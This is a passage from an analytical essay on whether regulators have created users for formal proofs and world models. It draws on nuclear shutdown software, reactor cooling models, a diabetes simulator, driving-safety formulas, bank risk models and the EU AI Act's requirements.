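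Testing also found faults that the proofs could not have, including errors in two small but critical calculations where the SPARK tools could not handle rounding precisely. Many of the faults found in system validation testing were in the original requirements or in how the engineers had turned them into Z. King and colleagues, most of whom worked for Praxis, warn that they had not compared how serious the faults were, and that 330 faults from one project cannot settle the matter. Still, their figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that the standard demanded the impossible, at least for a program running on a single processor. They doubt they could have achieved as much on a heavily distributed system.

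The customer, which had insisted on formal evidence against the wishes of much of its own industry, did not review any of the proofs and apparently took them on trust. A separate team inside Praxis checked a sample of the Z proofs and found only typing errors.

### What became of the mandate

The SHOLIS engineers ran into limits in their tools and had the tools changed. The specification of one procedure was 315 lines long, and a complete one for the program's main scheduler would have been at least ten times longer, because the tools could not treat a whole component as a single item in a proof. The SPARK release current in 2000 had some support for treating components this way. In a message to a system safety mailing list (*systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32*), Chapman (2016), one of the engineers, recalled waiting overnight or through whole weekends for the prover in 1996, and said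 that all of the SHOLIS proofs could still be repeated, now in a few minutes.

SPARK already existed, however, when the mandate brought it a customer with strict requirements. Researchers first defined the language in 1987, two years before the draft standard, and it grew out of work at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a government defence laboratory.

The ministry declared Def Stan 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005. According to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014), people expected a companion standard, 00-56, to provide guidance on buying and developing safety-related software, but several attempts to provide this guidance achieved little. Meanwhile, the obsolete standard remained one of the most downloaded defence standards. In 2014 the ministry was preparing to reissue 00-55, partly because it needed clarity and consistency in its purchasing.

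Those downloads suggest that people wanted guidance, but not necessarily that they wanted to prove things. Jones and Thomas report that issue 3 of the standard recommended civil standards such as DO-178 and IEC 61508. DO-178 gives credit for proof and IEC 61508 recommends it, so the ministry had moved from requiring proof, the strongest kind of rule, to weaker rules that its suppliers already knew.

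### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the English coast, had the first reactor in the UK with a programmable primary protection system, the equipment that shuts a reactor down when conditions become dangerous. The American company Westinghouse wrote the system's software, about 100,000 lines, from two specification documents, neither of them formal. After Westinghouse had written the software, the regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, decided that it needed formal verification.

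Analysts in the UK used MALPAS, a program-analysis tool that came out of the same defence laboratory as the research behind SPARK. MALPAS could not read Westinghouse's programming language, so someone first had to write a translator. The analysts also had to turn the two specification documents into mathematics by hand, and to write the detailed specifications of individual components from the code. This carried the same risk as the contracts Airbus developers wrote after the code, so people still had to compare the specifications with what the designers had intended. Jones and Thomas call the result partial formal verification.

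The work ran from January 1989 to 1993, with a team of more than 80 people at its peak. It cost £7 million, or about £70 per line of code. In a 1995 review, Nuclear Electric, which ran the station, attributed the cost largely to translating the specifications by hand and concluded that companies should plan for such checks during design. That advice could help with the next reactor only if its regulator announced the requirement before the supplier started writing the code.

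Jones and Thomas use the case to argue against separating the people who develop software from those who verify it. The case also shows how much a regulator can achieve by insisting. Nobody had designed the software for proof, the tool did not support its language, and the supplier was on another continent, yet the analysis was finished within five years. Afterwards, the translator would have been useful only to someone else with critical software in the same language.

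### Darlington

At Darlington, a nuclear station east of Toronto, a dispute over shutdown software grew into one over the whole station's licence. Each of the four reactors has two independent shutdown systems, one that drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core and one that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Ontario Hydro, the utility that ran the station, and AECL, the state company that developed the shutdown systems, decided to put all the systems' decision-making in software. They expected this to save about C$1 million and make late changes easier. In 1982 the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, said it had no objection in principle.

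For *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (1993), Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston interviewed people on all sides about what followed. By 1987 the Board could not tell from the documents whether the software met its requirements. It hired David Parnas, a computer scientist, who judged the software inadequate for its purpose and wanted it restructured. Ontario Hydro replied that the code had a good record and that rewriting it could introduce new errors. In January 1989, with the two sides stuck, Parnas proposed a systematic mathematical comparison of the code with its requirements.

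No law or standard required the comparison. The Board needed to be convinced, Ontario Hydro would not rewrite the software, and the comparison was the only remaining option both would accept. Neither Ontario Hydro nor AECL knew anything about formal methods at the time.

They divided the work among three groups. The first rewrote the requirements as tables that gave mathematical conditions and the output required for each. The second worked backwards from the code to produce tables of what each routine did. The third tried to show that the two sets of tables agreed. If, for example, the requirements called for a shutdown above a certain pressure and the code shut down at that exact pressure as well, the tables would differ in one place. Ontario Hydro's safety division decided whether such differences mattered, and the developers changed the code only where safety was at stake.

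Almost all of this was manual. The groups produced many of the tables in Microsoft Excel, and at one point 25 to 30 people were working on the comparison. One consultant came for six weeks and stayed nearly ten months because completion was always "two weeks away". The work took about 35 person-years. The first shutdown system contained only about 2,500 executable lines, but the specifications, code and proofs for each system filled 25 three-inch binders.

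The Board licensed the station for low-power operation in November 1989, after the first system had passed, and for full power in February 1990.

### The price of waiting

Verifying the shutdown computers cost C$4 million, a quarter of their C$16 million cost and four times the saving they were supposed to bring. Craigen and colleagues estimated that the delay lasted at least two or three months and perhaps as long as a year, with interest payments of C$20 million a month. The delay therefore cost between C$40 million and C$240 million, at least ten times as much as the verification. Parnas pointed out that vibration and faulty bearings also held up the station, so the software may not have caused all of the delay.

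A regulator that can delay a project of this size hardly needs any other penalty. The engineer in charge of the comparison could choose from Ontario Hydro's best staff once managers saw that his work was holding up the licence. Because of the same urgency, nobody took the time to build tools. Craigen and colleagues thought that existing theorem provers could have done much of the manual work, and that most of the cost came from doing it by hand while learning an unfamiliar technique.

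The participants disagreed about how much the work had improved safety. According to Parnas, the review uncovered a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Dominic Chan, who led the work on the requirements at AECL, recommended writing requirements formally but felt that the proofs had done little except convince the Board. Nancy Leveson, a software-safety researcher hired by Ontario Hydro, used a different technique, working backwards through the code from possible accidents to their causes. Her review found no errors that could cause an accident, but it led the developers to make 42 changes. Craigen and colleagues conclude that the formal comparison exposed a few discrepancies that affected safety. It is much harder to say whether a cheaper method would have exposed them too.

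The Board's reviewer, Richard Taylor, needed one to two months to learn the notation. He then wrote many of the proofs himself and questioned Ontario Hydro whenever his results differed from theirs. This is a much better model for an assessor than the ministry's handling of SHOLIS, but it requires a regulator that can spare somebody for months, and the Board had far fewer staff than the companies it supervised.

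Even with the proofs, the Board approved the software only temporarily. In the letter accompanying the full-power licence, it called the software acceptable for the present but unsuitable in the longer term, and wanted it redesigned once a suitable standard existed. Taylor explained that the software was safe to run but not maintainable. The next change to a badly organised program may be as hard to verify as the original program.

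Together with the Board, the companies began writing standards for future safety-critical software and developing tools, mostly for documentation. They also expected to use similar techniques on other critical projects. However, some managers became reluctant to replace hardware with software, even where it made technical and economic sense, because they could not predict what licensing would cost. Craigen and colleagues believe that the companies would have abandoned the software at Darlington and gone back to hardware, but obtaining the equipment would have taken a year. A proof requirement can therefore reduce demand for proofs by leading companies to build systems that do not need them.

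### Early demands and late ones

The SHOLIS and Darlington programs were roughly similar in size, at about 27,000 lines of declarations and statements and 26,000 lines of code respectively. On SHOLIS, the formal specification, high-level design and all the proofs took about 2.6 person-years, or 13.5% of a total of 19. Darlington took 35 person-years. The comparison is rough, because Ontario Hydro had to develop its method as it worked and Praxis proved full correctness only for the most critical parts of its code. But the difference is more than tenfold and would likely remain large after correcting for these factors. The most obvious explanation is that Praxis knew from the start what it would have to prove.

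What remained afterwards also varied.

| Project | Tools | People | Models or methods that others could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOLIS | improvements to SPARK | four experienced engineers, three of them new to its provers | worked examples in the 1997 edition of the standard |
| Sizewell B | a translator for one programming language | more than 80 people at the peak | advice to plan for verification during design |
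| Darlington | documentation tools, still in development in 1993 | staff at the utility, the developer and the regulator | a way of writing requirements as tables, and a start on new standards |

This is more than three approved systems, but far from a shared stock of models. It also fits what Craigen and colleagues found when they studied twelve industrial projects, including Darlington. Organisations that had used formal methods successfully still used them on only a small part of their work. A lack of tools had generally not stopped project teams, because they built or adapted what they needed.

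The prospect of a permanent requirement may deter more companies than the cost of a single proof does. That prospect was the reason for the objection at NATS to showing the regulator proofs for iFACTS. The fear seems reasonable, given that Darlington left Ontario Hydro and AECL convinced that they would have to do something similar again. Suppose submitting a proof would save a company £1 million now, but the company sees a 10% chance that doing so would force it to spend an extra £2 million on each of its next ten systems. The expected extra cost is £2 million, which exceeds the saving, so the company does better not to submit the proof.

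A regulator could weaken this incentive by stating in advance which systems will need proof. Ontario Hydro's engineers asked for much the same thing after their experience. They wanted an agreed standard and no changes to the licensing rules during design.

Praxis had shown on an earlier NATS project that a supplier may want formal methods for its own reasons. While still bidding for the contract, it wrote a formal specification of an air traffic information system, which led it to send NATS more than 100 requests for clarification. Praxis needed to know exactly what it was promising, because the contract was worth more than its annual turnover and it had agreed to repair any major faults free for five years. No regulator had to ask for the specification, but it described what the software should do, much like those at Darlington and Sizewell.

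The proofs in all these projects covered little outside the computer. The SHOLIS proofs took the helicopter's limits from a database and treated the sensor readings as correct. Where the program depended on other software that controlled hardware, the engineers often represented that software with a named function and assumed nothing about how it behaved. At Darlington, the requirements described the numbers that the software received and sent. Parnas would have preferred requirements that described physical quantities, such as the actual pressure in the reactor instead of the sensor reading. Ontario Hydro would then have had to describe how its instruments behave and what they can miss, which is the beginning of a formal world model. The Board had asked whether the code met its requirements, and the companies could answer that without such a model.

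## Have regulators created users for models of the physical or social world before?

Since 1974, 15 years before Canada licensed Darlington, US regulators have required anyone who wants to run an ordinary nuclear power plant to calculate what would happen inside it if a cooling pipe broke. That calculation needs a description of the reactor itself, not just of its software. Other regulators have accepted or prescribed models of diabetic patients, careful drivers and bank losses. Nearly all of these models are calculations or simulations, not proofs. Most of them have users because of a regulator, whereas the railway model for the Flushing line had a customer who chose to buy it.

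### A broken pipe

In a loss-of-coolant accident, the water that carries heat away from the nuclear fuel escapes through a break. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so an emergency system has to supply new water before the metal cladding around the fuel fails. Engineers have to calculate whether that system would work, because nobody can test it by breaking the main pipe of a working power station.

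Early computer models of reactors were crude. *Satan's Code* (2011), by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a 1959 program that covered a single fuel rod and took minutes to produce one data point. In the 1960s, the reactor maker Westinghouse had a program that represented the whole reactor system as three volumes of fluid. Engineers were confident that such programs would show that existing designs were overly cautious. In 1970 Westinghouse unveiled a much better program, SATAN, which used 70 volumes. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated reactors, found errors in it that suggested the emergency cooling might fail.

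The AEC opened a public hearing in January 1972. According to Ford and Kendall (1974), the participants included the AEC's own regulatory staff, the four US reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The hearing lasted 135 days, produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript and showed how little anyone knew about what would happen in such an accident.

The AEC issued its rule in January 1974. The current version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, still limits the calculated temperature of the cladding to 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). Applicants must calculate that temperature with an acceptable "evaluation model", which means the computer programs and everything else needed to apply them to an accident, including assumptions and parameter values. They must consider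 enough different pipe breaks to be sure of including the worst, up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe. This is very close to the arrangement Dalrymple and colleagues propose for AI, with the evaluation model as the world model and the temperature limit as part of the specification.

The AEC issued the rule without waiting for the physics to improve. The rule's appendix, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix K to Part 50*, prescribed many of the equations and required applicants to assume the worst where knowledge was poor.

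| Part of the accident | What Appendix K makes the model assume |
|---|---|
| Power before the break | The reactor was running 2% above its licensed power, in case the instruments were wrong |
| Heat from radioactive decay | 1.2 times the values in a 1971 draft standard |
| Early emergency water, for some breaks | All of it is lost until steam stops carrying it out through the break |
| Boiling on the fuel rods | Once efficient boiling fails at some point on a rod, it does not resume there while the reactor is losing pressure |
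| Emergency equipment | The most damaging single failure has already happened |

Applicants also had to describe the model in enough detail for a technical review, show how sensitive its results were to their choices, compare its predictions with experiments where practicable, and hand over the complete program if the regulator asked. Reactor makers responded quickly. A November 1974 list in the NRC's files (NRC 1974) includes reports on evaluation models from Combustion Engineering and General Electric.

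### What better physics was worth

Each pessimistic assumption raised the calculated temperature. Some plants had to run at lower power to stay below the limit, which gave their owners a reason to want a more accurate model. The public paid for much of the research. The NRC ran 36 experiments at LOFT, a test reactor in Idaho, and an international group paid for eight more between 1983 and 1989, according to the OECD LOFT Project. GRS (2021), a German reactor-safety organisation, describes a joint programme in which Germany and Japan built large test facilities while the United States supplied advanced instruments and checked one of its computer codes against the results.

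By 1988 this research had shown that Appendix K greatly overestimated the temperatures. In the Federal Register (1988), the NRC announced that applicants could instead use a realistic model, provided that they compared it with experiments, estimated its uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. The NRC accepted a 95% probability as high enough. Applicants could also keep using an Appendix K model.

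Engineers often estimate that percentile by running the model many times with randomly chosen values for the uncertain inputs. The chance that n runs all fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. They can therefore be 95% confident that the hottest of 59 runs is above the 95th percentile, as long as the model and the ranges of its inputs are right.

The NRC estimated that a 5% increase in power would be worth between $18 million and $127 million to a plant over its remaining life. Westinghouse had 47 plants in operation and said that this accident limited most of them. One company could therefore build a model and spread the cost over dozens of reactors, which largely solved the problem of missing users. The NRC also expected its own work to be modest. It would review three or four general models, each taking about one staff-year, and could then quickly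 check their use at particular plants.

A later change rewarded better measurement in the same way. In *Final Rule*, Travers (2000) asked the NRC's commissioners to relax the assumption of a 2% error in measured reactor power, to allow small but profitable power increases. Under the amended appendix, an owner who can show that the instruments are more accurate may assume a smaller error and run the reactor at slightly higher power. A warehouse operator would have a similar incentive to measure how people walk if an inspector allowed faster robots wherever this had been done.

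### Sharing the code

The best-known family of programs is RELAP, from what is now Idaho National Laboratory. Mesina's *A History of RELAP Computer Codes* traces its growth, with funding from the AEC, from a program that modeled three volumes of fluid in 1966 to one that modeled as many as a hundred in 1973. Before each public release, the laboratory now compares the program's results with data in 54 test cases and runs more than 2,000 further checks. People also use RELAP to train plant operators and to study coolant in rocket engines, and the fluids it can model include blood.

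The NRC gave its codes away until the early 1980s. It then began supplying them to foreign governments in exchange for a set number of comparisons with experiments each year, and later for money as well. By 1997 the scheme had 23 member countries (Callan, 1997, *Commercial Use of NRC-Developed Thermal-Hydraulic Codes by Non-U.S. Organizations*). Members found errors and suggested corrections, and their comparisons covered more kinds of test than the NRC could have managed alone. Idaho National Laboratory maintains its own version partly with fees from a users' group and has reported 102 active licences. A research grant like ARIA's doesn't provide this kind of continuing support.

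Sharing also caused commercial disputes. In 1993 Siemens, ABB and two other foreign companies asked for permission to use the NRC's codes commercially. Westinghouse and General Electric, which had the most to gain from a common model in the United States, objected that this would put them at a disadvantage, and the NRC kept its ban. In 1997 Callan proposed a compromise that would let foreign members use the codes to analyse the safety of plants outside the United States but not to design new reactors.

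The NRC limited how far companies could share results. A commenter on the proposed 1988 change suggested that fuel suppliers shouldn't have to repeat a full accident analysis when new fuel didn't change the flow of water. The NRC agreed with the technical point but rejected the suggestion, because nobody would be clearly accountable for an error in another company's analysis. An AI regulator that approved a common model of pedestrians would also face the question of who was accountable if an error in the model led to an accident.

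### Errors that suit the owner

The nuclear rule also covers mistakes in the model. At least once a year, a plant owner must report every error or change that affects the calculated temperature. If the total exceeds 50 °F (28 °C), the owner must report within 30 days. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. An error that raises the calculated temperature by 40 °F and another that lowers it by 40 °F count as 80 °F, because both are reasons to doubt the model.

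This didn't prevent trouble at Maine Yankee, a plant whose owner had raised its thermal power from 2,440 MW to 2,700 MW in two steps. Yankee Atomic Electric performed the analyses using its own version of RELAP5. In December 1995 the NRC received an allegation that managers at Yankee Atomic Electric had known that the emergency cooling did not meet the requirements at the higher powers, and that the plant's owner had deliberately misled the NRC (Federal Register, 1996). An NRC team visited Yankee Atomic Electric's headquarters within weeks and concluded that nobody had shown that the program could reliably calculate the temperature for every size of small break (Federal Register, 1997). In a later letter listing apparent violations, the NRC described a misapplied formula that made the cooling look better than it was.

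The error favoured the owner, but that doesn't show it was deliberate. It came to light through an allegation, after the NRC had already approved the power increases, which is more worrying for a regulator. The program came from a respected family of programs, and the problem lay partly in how this company had adapted and applied it. Approving a model once is evidently not enough when each applicant can modify it.

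The NRC had a strong defence against such errors in principle, because it had its own models. It wrote in 1988 that twenty years of experience had shown that the most effective way to review a company's model was independent analysis with independent methods. To do this, a regulator needs programmers, experimental data and a budget for both.

### Three hundred virtual patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created users for a model of the human body by letting developers use it instead of animal trials. An artificial pancreas measures the glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes, calculates a dose of insulin and delivers it with a pump. Developers used to test the dosing program on animals before trying it on people. This was slow, and they learned little from it about how children differ from adults. In January 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the Universities of Virginia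 and Padova as a substitute for those trials.

The simulator uses differential equations to follow glucose from a meal through the gut into the blood and tissues, and insulin from under the skin to the places where it acts. Its builders started with data from 204 people without diabetes who had eaten meals containing chemical tracers, then adapted the model to type 1 diabetes. They created 300 virtual patients, 100 each of adults, adolescents and children, by varying traits such as body weight and insulin sensitivity.

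To validate the simulator, the two universities checked whether its virtual patients varied as much as real patients in their response to insulin, and whether it could reproduce glucose readings from clinical studies, including some in which doctors had deliberately lowered patients' glucose. The FDA judged the results. Much of the money for the wider research came from the US National Institutes of Health and JDRF, a diabetes charity.

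Dozens of academic groups and several companies have since used the simulator, so the benefits of building it extended well beyond one product. Its builders have also kept improving it. A 2014 version modeled dangerously low glucose more accurately, and a later one let a patient's insulin sensitivity vary during the day, which matters for patients who need different doses at breakfast and dinner.

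A company could tune a controller to the virtual patients rather than to real ones. A widely distributed version of the simulator contains only 30 virtual patients, so testing on the full population can still reveal a controller overfitted to those 30. More importantly, the FDA accepted simulation only as a substitute for animal trials. Human trials came next, and a controller that worked only in the simulator would soon fail in them. A rule that approved an AI system for general use based on a model would rely on that model more heavily than the FDA relied on the simulator.

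### The careful driver

Road regulators have gone further and written the model into the rule. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without the driver's attention. It originally applied at up to 60 km/h, and amendments that took effect in 2023 raised this to 130 km/h. One requirement concerns a slower car that cuts in ahead. If v is the difference in speed, the system must avoid a collision whenever

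gap > v²/(2 × 6) + 0.35v

The 6 is a braking rate in m/s² and the 0.35 is a delay in seconds. The formula, which has the same structure as the one for the warehouse robot, applies if the other car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement is visible for at least 0.72 s before it enters the lane. An automated car travelling at 60 km/h must therefore cope with a car travelling at 30 km/h that cuts in more than 8.7 m ahead.

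The regulation also contains guidance for deciding which collisions an automated system should prevent, based on a model of a competent and careful human driver. This driver notices danger when the other car has drifted 0.375 m from its usual path, takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and needs another 0.75 s to start braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². In the same example, the driver could avoid a collision if the gap was at least 16.5 m when they noticed the drift. The model assumes good grip on the road.

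The values come partly from Japanese research on drivers. The European Commission's research centre later contributed a second model, which slows down gently before a situation becomes critical. Public bodies and industry groups therefore paid for the first version, and any manufacturer can copy it from the regulation for free. A manufacturer can't choose a reaction time that suits its product. It can try to influence the committee that sets the number, but only in front of everyone who attends, including its competitors.

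Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems and was then owned by Intel, approached the same problem from the supplier's side. In 2017 three of its researchers, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for how a careful automated car should behave. The safe distance behind another car in the same lane is

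vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the least it will brake afterwards, and B is the most the front car might brake. Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 4 m/s². If the front car can brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 58 m. If the developer assumes it can brake at only 6 m/s², the distance falls to 45 m.

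RSS is the only one of these models that came with a mathematical proof, which shows that no collision occurs if every car obeys the rules and the assumptions about braking and response times hold. As with the robot, the proof is valid for both the cautious and the convenient value of B, but only the cautious one protects the passengers if the car in front brakes at 8 m/s².

Standard 2846, published by the engineering association IEEE in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model must make about other road users, such as how fast they may accelerate or how long they take to respond. It does not fix the values, so a regulator that adopted it would still have to choose them. Intel and Mobileye had offered RSS as a starting point for the standard, and other companies could contribute to the result. Mobileye had a fairly clear incentive, since a supplier benefits when customers and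 authorities become familiar with its way of defining careful driving.

### Cash flows in Python

Attempts in finance have gone less well. In April 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed that companies selling asset-backed securities should file a computer program alongside them. Such a security pays investors from a pool of loans, under rules that set who gets paid first. Suppose a $100 million pool supports $80 million of senior securities and $20 million of junior ones. If the pool loses $25 million, the junior investors lose everything and the senior investors lose $5 million. Real contracts run to hundreds of pages, and before the 2008 crisis many buyers relied on credit ratings instead of working through them.

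The SEC wanted the payment rules published on its website as source code in Python, a common programming language. Investors could have entered their own assumptions about defaults, early repayments and interest rates to see what they would receive. Issuers would have paid for the program, and anyone could have reused it.

Some issuers worried that they would be liable if the program and the written contract disagreed. Specialist firms already sold models of these securities, so large investors could buy much of what the SEC wanted to make free. When the SEC adopted its final rules in August 2014, it left out the Python requirement but made issuers of several types of security publish detailed data on each loan.

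Even if the SEC had adopted it, the program would have modelled only the contract, and users would have had to supply their own assumptions about how borrowers behave. Modelling a contract is an exact task, much like describing the inside of a computer. The hard part of a world model for mortgages is predicting how many people will stop paying when house prices fall, and the loan data is probably more useful for studying that than the program would have been. A regulator that cannot get companies to build a model may still be able to make them publish the information others need to build one.

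### Banks that model their own risk

Banking regulators got banks to build models of borrowers and markets on a large scale. The Basel Committee, which brings together banking supervisors from the main financial centres, allowed banks to use their own models for trading risk from 1996 and for credit risk under rules it published in 2004. A bank might estimate the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and a formula in the rules converts the estimate into the capital the bank must hold against losses. A lower estimate saves the bank money because it can hold less capital, which is expensive.

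The banks paid for these models and kept them private. National supervisors had to approve the models, but unlike the NRC, they could not run experiments, and the data were often too sparse to expose an optimistic estimate. If a bank holds a thousand independent loans, each with a 0.1% chance of default in a year, it should expect one default, but there is a 37% chance of none. A bank that claimed a rate of 0.05% could therefore look right for years. Defaults also tend to cluster in recessions, which makes the good years even less informative.

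Trading models are easier to check because they make a prediction every day. They estimate value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, and supervisors count how many days out of 250 the bank exceeds it. Two or three is normal, while ten or more puts the model in a red zone and raises the capital requirement. But even daily checks can catch a faulty model too late. In January 2012 the JPMorgan unit behind the "London Whale" losses adopted a new model that roughly halved its reported risk. The bank's investigation later found that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved one of the model's inputs. The trades lost about $6 billion.

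In 2013 the Basel Committee published a study in which 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical borrowers. At the extremes, their assessments differed enough to move a bank's reported capital ratio from 10% to 8% or 12%. The Committee also found that up to three-quarters of the variation in risk weights across banks' actual loan books reflected real differences in risk. The rest came from differences in banks' and supervisors' practices.

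Research on individual loans is less favorable to the banks. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks that began using their own models. The banks reported lower probabilities of default for loans under the new approach than for comparable loans under the old one, but more of the borrowers defaulted. The banks also charged these borrowers higher interest, which suggests the loan officers knew about risks the models left out.

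The Basel Committee responded in 2017 with an output floor. Once it is fully in force, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the amount that standard formulas give. If the standard formulas give $100 billion and the bank's models give $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion, and a minimum capital requirement of 8% rises from $4 billion to $5.8 billion. The floor limits how much a bank can gain from optimistic models. But a bank already at the floor also cannot reduce its capital requirement further when a more accurate model gives a lower figure.

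Much of the contrast with nuclear power comes from the availability of independent evidence. Banks and nuclear companies both profit from a favourable model, but the NRC could check a company's calculation against test reactors and its own codes. A bank regulator cannot create a recession to test which bank's model is right. In social settings, regulators may therefore have to fix the important values themselves, as the road regulators did, even though this gives up some of the accuracy that a company's own data could provide.

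### What a proof would add

An evaluation model calculates the temperature for selected breaks and input values. A proof would have to cover every break and every combination of input values within stated ranges. It would also need a limit on the error RELAP introduces into the solution of the equations by dividing a continuous flow into a finite number of volumes and time steps. Finally, it would need limits on the error in the formulas that engineers have fitted to experiments, and those limits would have to rest on the experiments because no theorem could justify them.

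Engineers already have some of these limits, because pessimistic assumptions such as the factor of 1.2 for decay heat are bounds of a kind. Other limits would need work. In 1988 the NRC acknowledged that one heat-transfer formula in existing models sometimes overstated the cooling, but it let companies keep using the formula because the models were so pessimistic elsewhere. That judgement was reasonable, and comparisons with more realistic codes supported it, but a proof checker would accept it only if somebody proved that the pessimism always outweighed the error.

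For the artificial pancreas, a proof would replace the 300 patients with ranges of weight, insulin sensitivity and meal size, and show that no patient within those ranges ever reaches a dangerous glucose level. If the ranges were wide enough to include everyone, there might be no dose that is safe for all of them. A warehouse robot that must allow for people running at 100 km/h has the same problem.

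The driving rules need the fewest additions to support formal proof. The cut-in formula in Regulation 157 could already serve as a specification, and Mitsch and colleagues proved something very similar for robots. A manufacturer would still have to connect the proof to a real car, whose camera may not recognise a motorcycle and whose brakes may be wet.

The bank models are the furthest from supporting a formal proof. It would be safe to assume that every borrower might default at once, but no bank could lend under that assumption. Any narrower assumption is a claim about how likely borrowers are to default together, and the evidence for it comes from a handful of past recessions.

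## Does any current AI law or standard require proof?

As of October 2026, no major AI law appears to require a mathematical proof, and AI laws contain few numerical limits like those in nuclear and banking rules. They mostly require developers to test their systems, manage the risks and document both. A few technical standards include proof as an option.

| Law or standard | What it calls for | Place of formal proof |
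|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | risk management, tests against thresholds, documentation | not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | model evaluations, including adversarial tests | not mentioned |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | published safety frameworks, incident reports | not mentioned |
| European aviation guidance on machine learning | evidence about the data, the training and the finished model | accepted for some purposes |
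| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | a method for proving that a neural network is robust | the subject of the standard, which is voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | nothing, since it only gives information about AI in safety functions | no requirements |

### What Europe asks of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules cover high-risk systems. These include stand-alone software for sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, and safety components of regulated products such as lifts.

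The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to identify foreseeable risks and reduce them until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The article does not set the thresholds or specify who judges the remaining risk, so the provider initially does both. One maker of recruitment software might aim to wrongly reject no more than 1% of suitable applicants, while another might accept 5%.

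The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors in their surroundings, particularly errors that arise from dealing with people. The article only has the Commission encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. It doesn't require a model of how people behave, though such a requirement would fit naturally here. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, suggests documenting error rates and robustness test results.

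A provider could submit a proof under either article, since neither limits what counts as evidence, but it would still have to run tests because Article 9 always requires them. The Act itself therefore offers nothing like the credit that DO-333 gives in aviation. A proof would be an extra expense unless a later standard reduced the testing required of companies that had one.

Often nobody outside the company would read the proof. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas of stand-alone high-risk AI. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider that has applied the official standards may choose between assessing itself and going to an independent body, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*. In a self-assessment, the provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical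 documentation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. A developer reviewing its own proof is unlikely to object to a convenient assumption it made, such as a walking speed.

If the warehouse robot's maker used a neural network to recognise people, the network would be a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent injuries. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved machinery, including this robot, out of the main system of the AI Act. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. It could then ask robot makers to state and justify their value of V, but it is not obliged to.

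### How late standards delayed the law

Companies can hardly tell what "appropriate level" requires of them, so the AI Act relies on harmonised standards for the details. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following a listed standard complies with the requirements that standard covers.

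The Commission originally asked for the standards by the end of April 2025. In October 2025, with most of the work unfinished, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the earlier consultation had gone well, leaving comments from the consultation for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. Meanwhile, AESIA, Spain's AI agency, issued a non-binding guide to help companies until the standards arrived.

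In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for products. Parliament and the member states kept the two dates but dropped the link to standards and guidance. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that the delay was meant to give policymakers time to produce standards, tools and guidelines.

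Dropping the link between the start of the duties and the completion of the standards was probably wise. Many of the experts who write standards work for companies that will have to follow them, so a slow committee could have delayed its own members' obligations. With fixed dates, the duties begin even if the standards are late, so delay also hurts the companies.

The final regulation cites late standards as one reason for the postponement, along with delays in setting up national authorities and the bodies that assess products. The deadline for stand-alone systems moved 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for systems in regulated products moved a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation also clarifies a grace period for existing designs. If a company lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without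 meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives a company with a finished product a reason to launch before the deadline.

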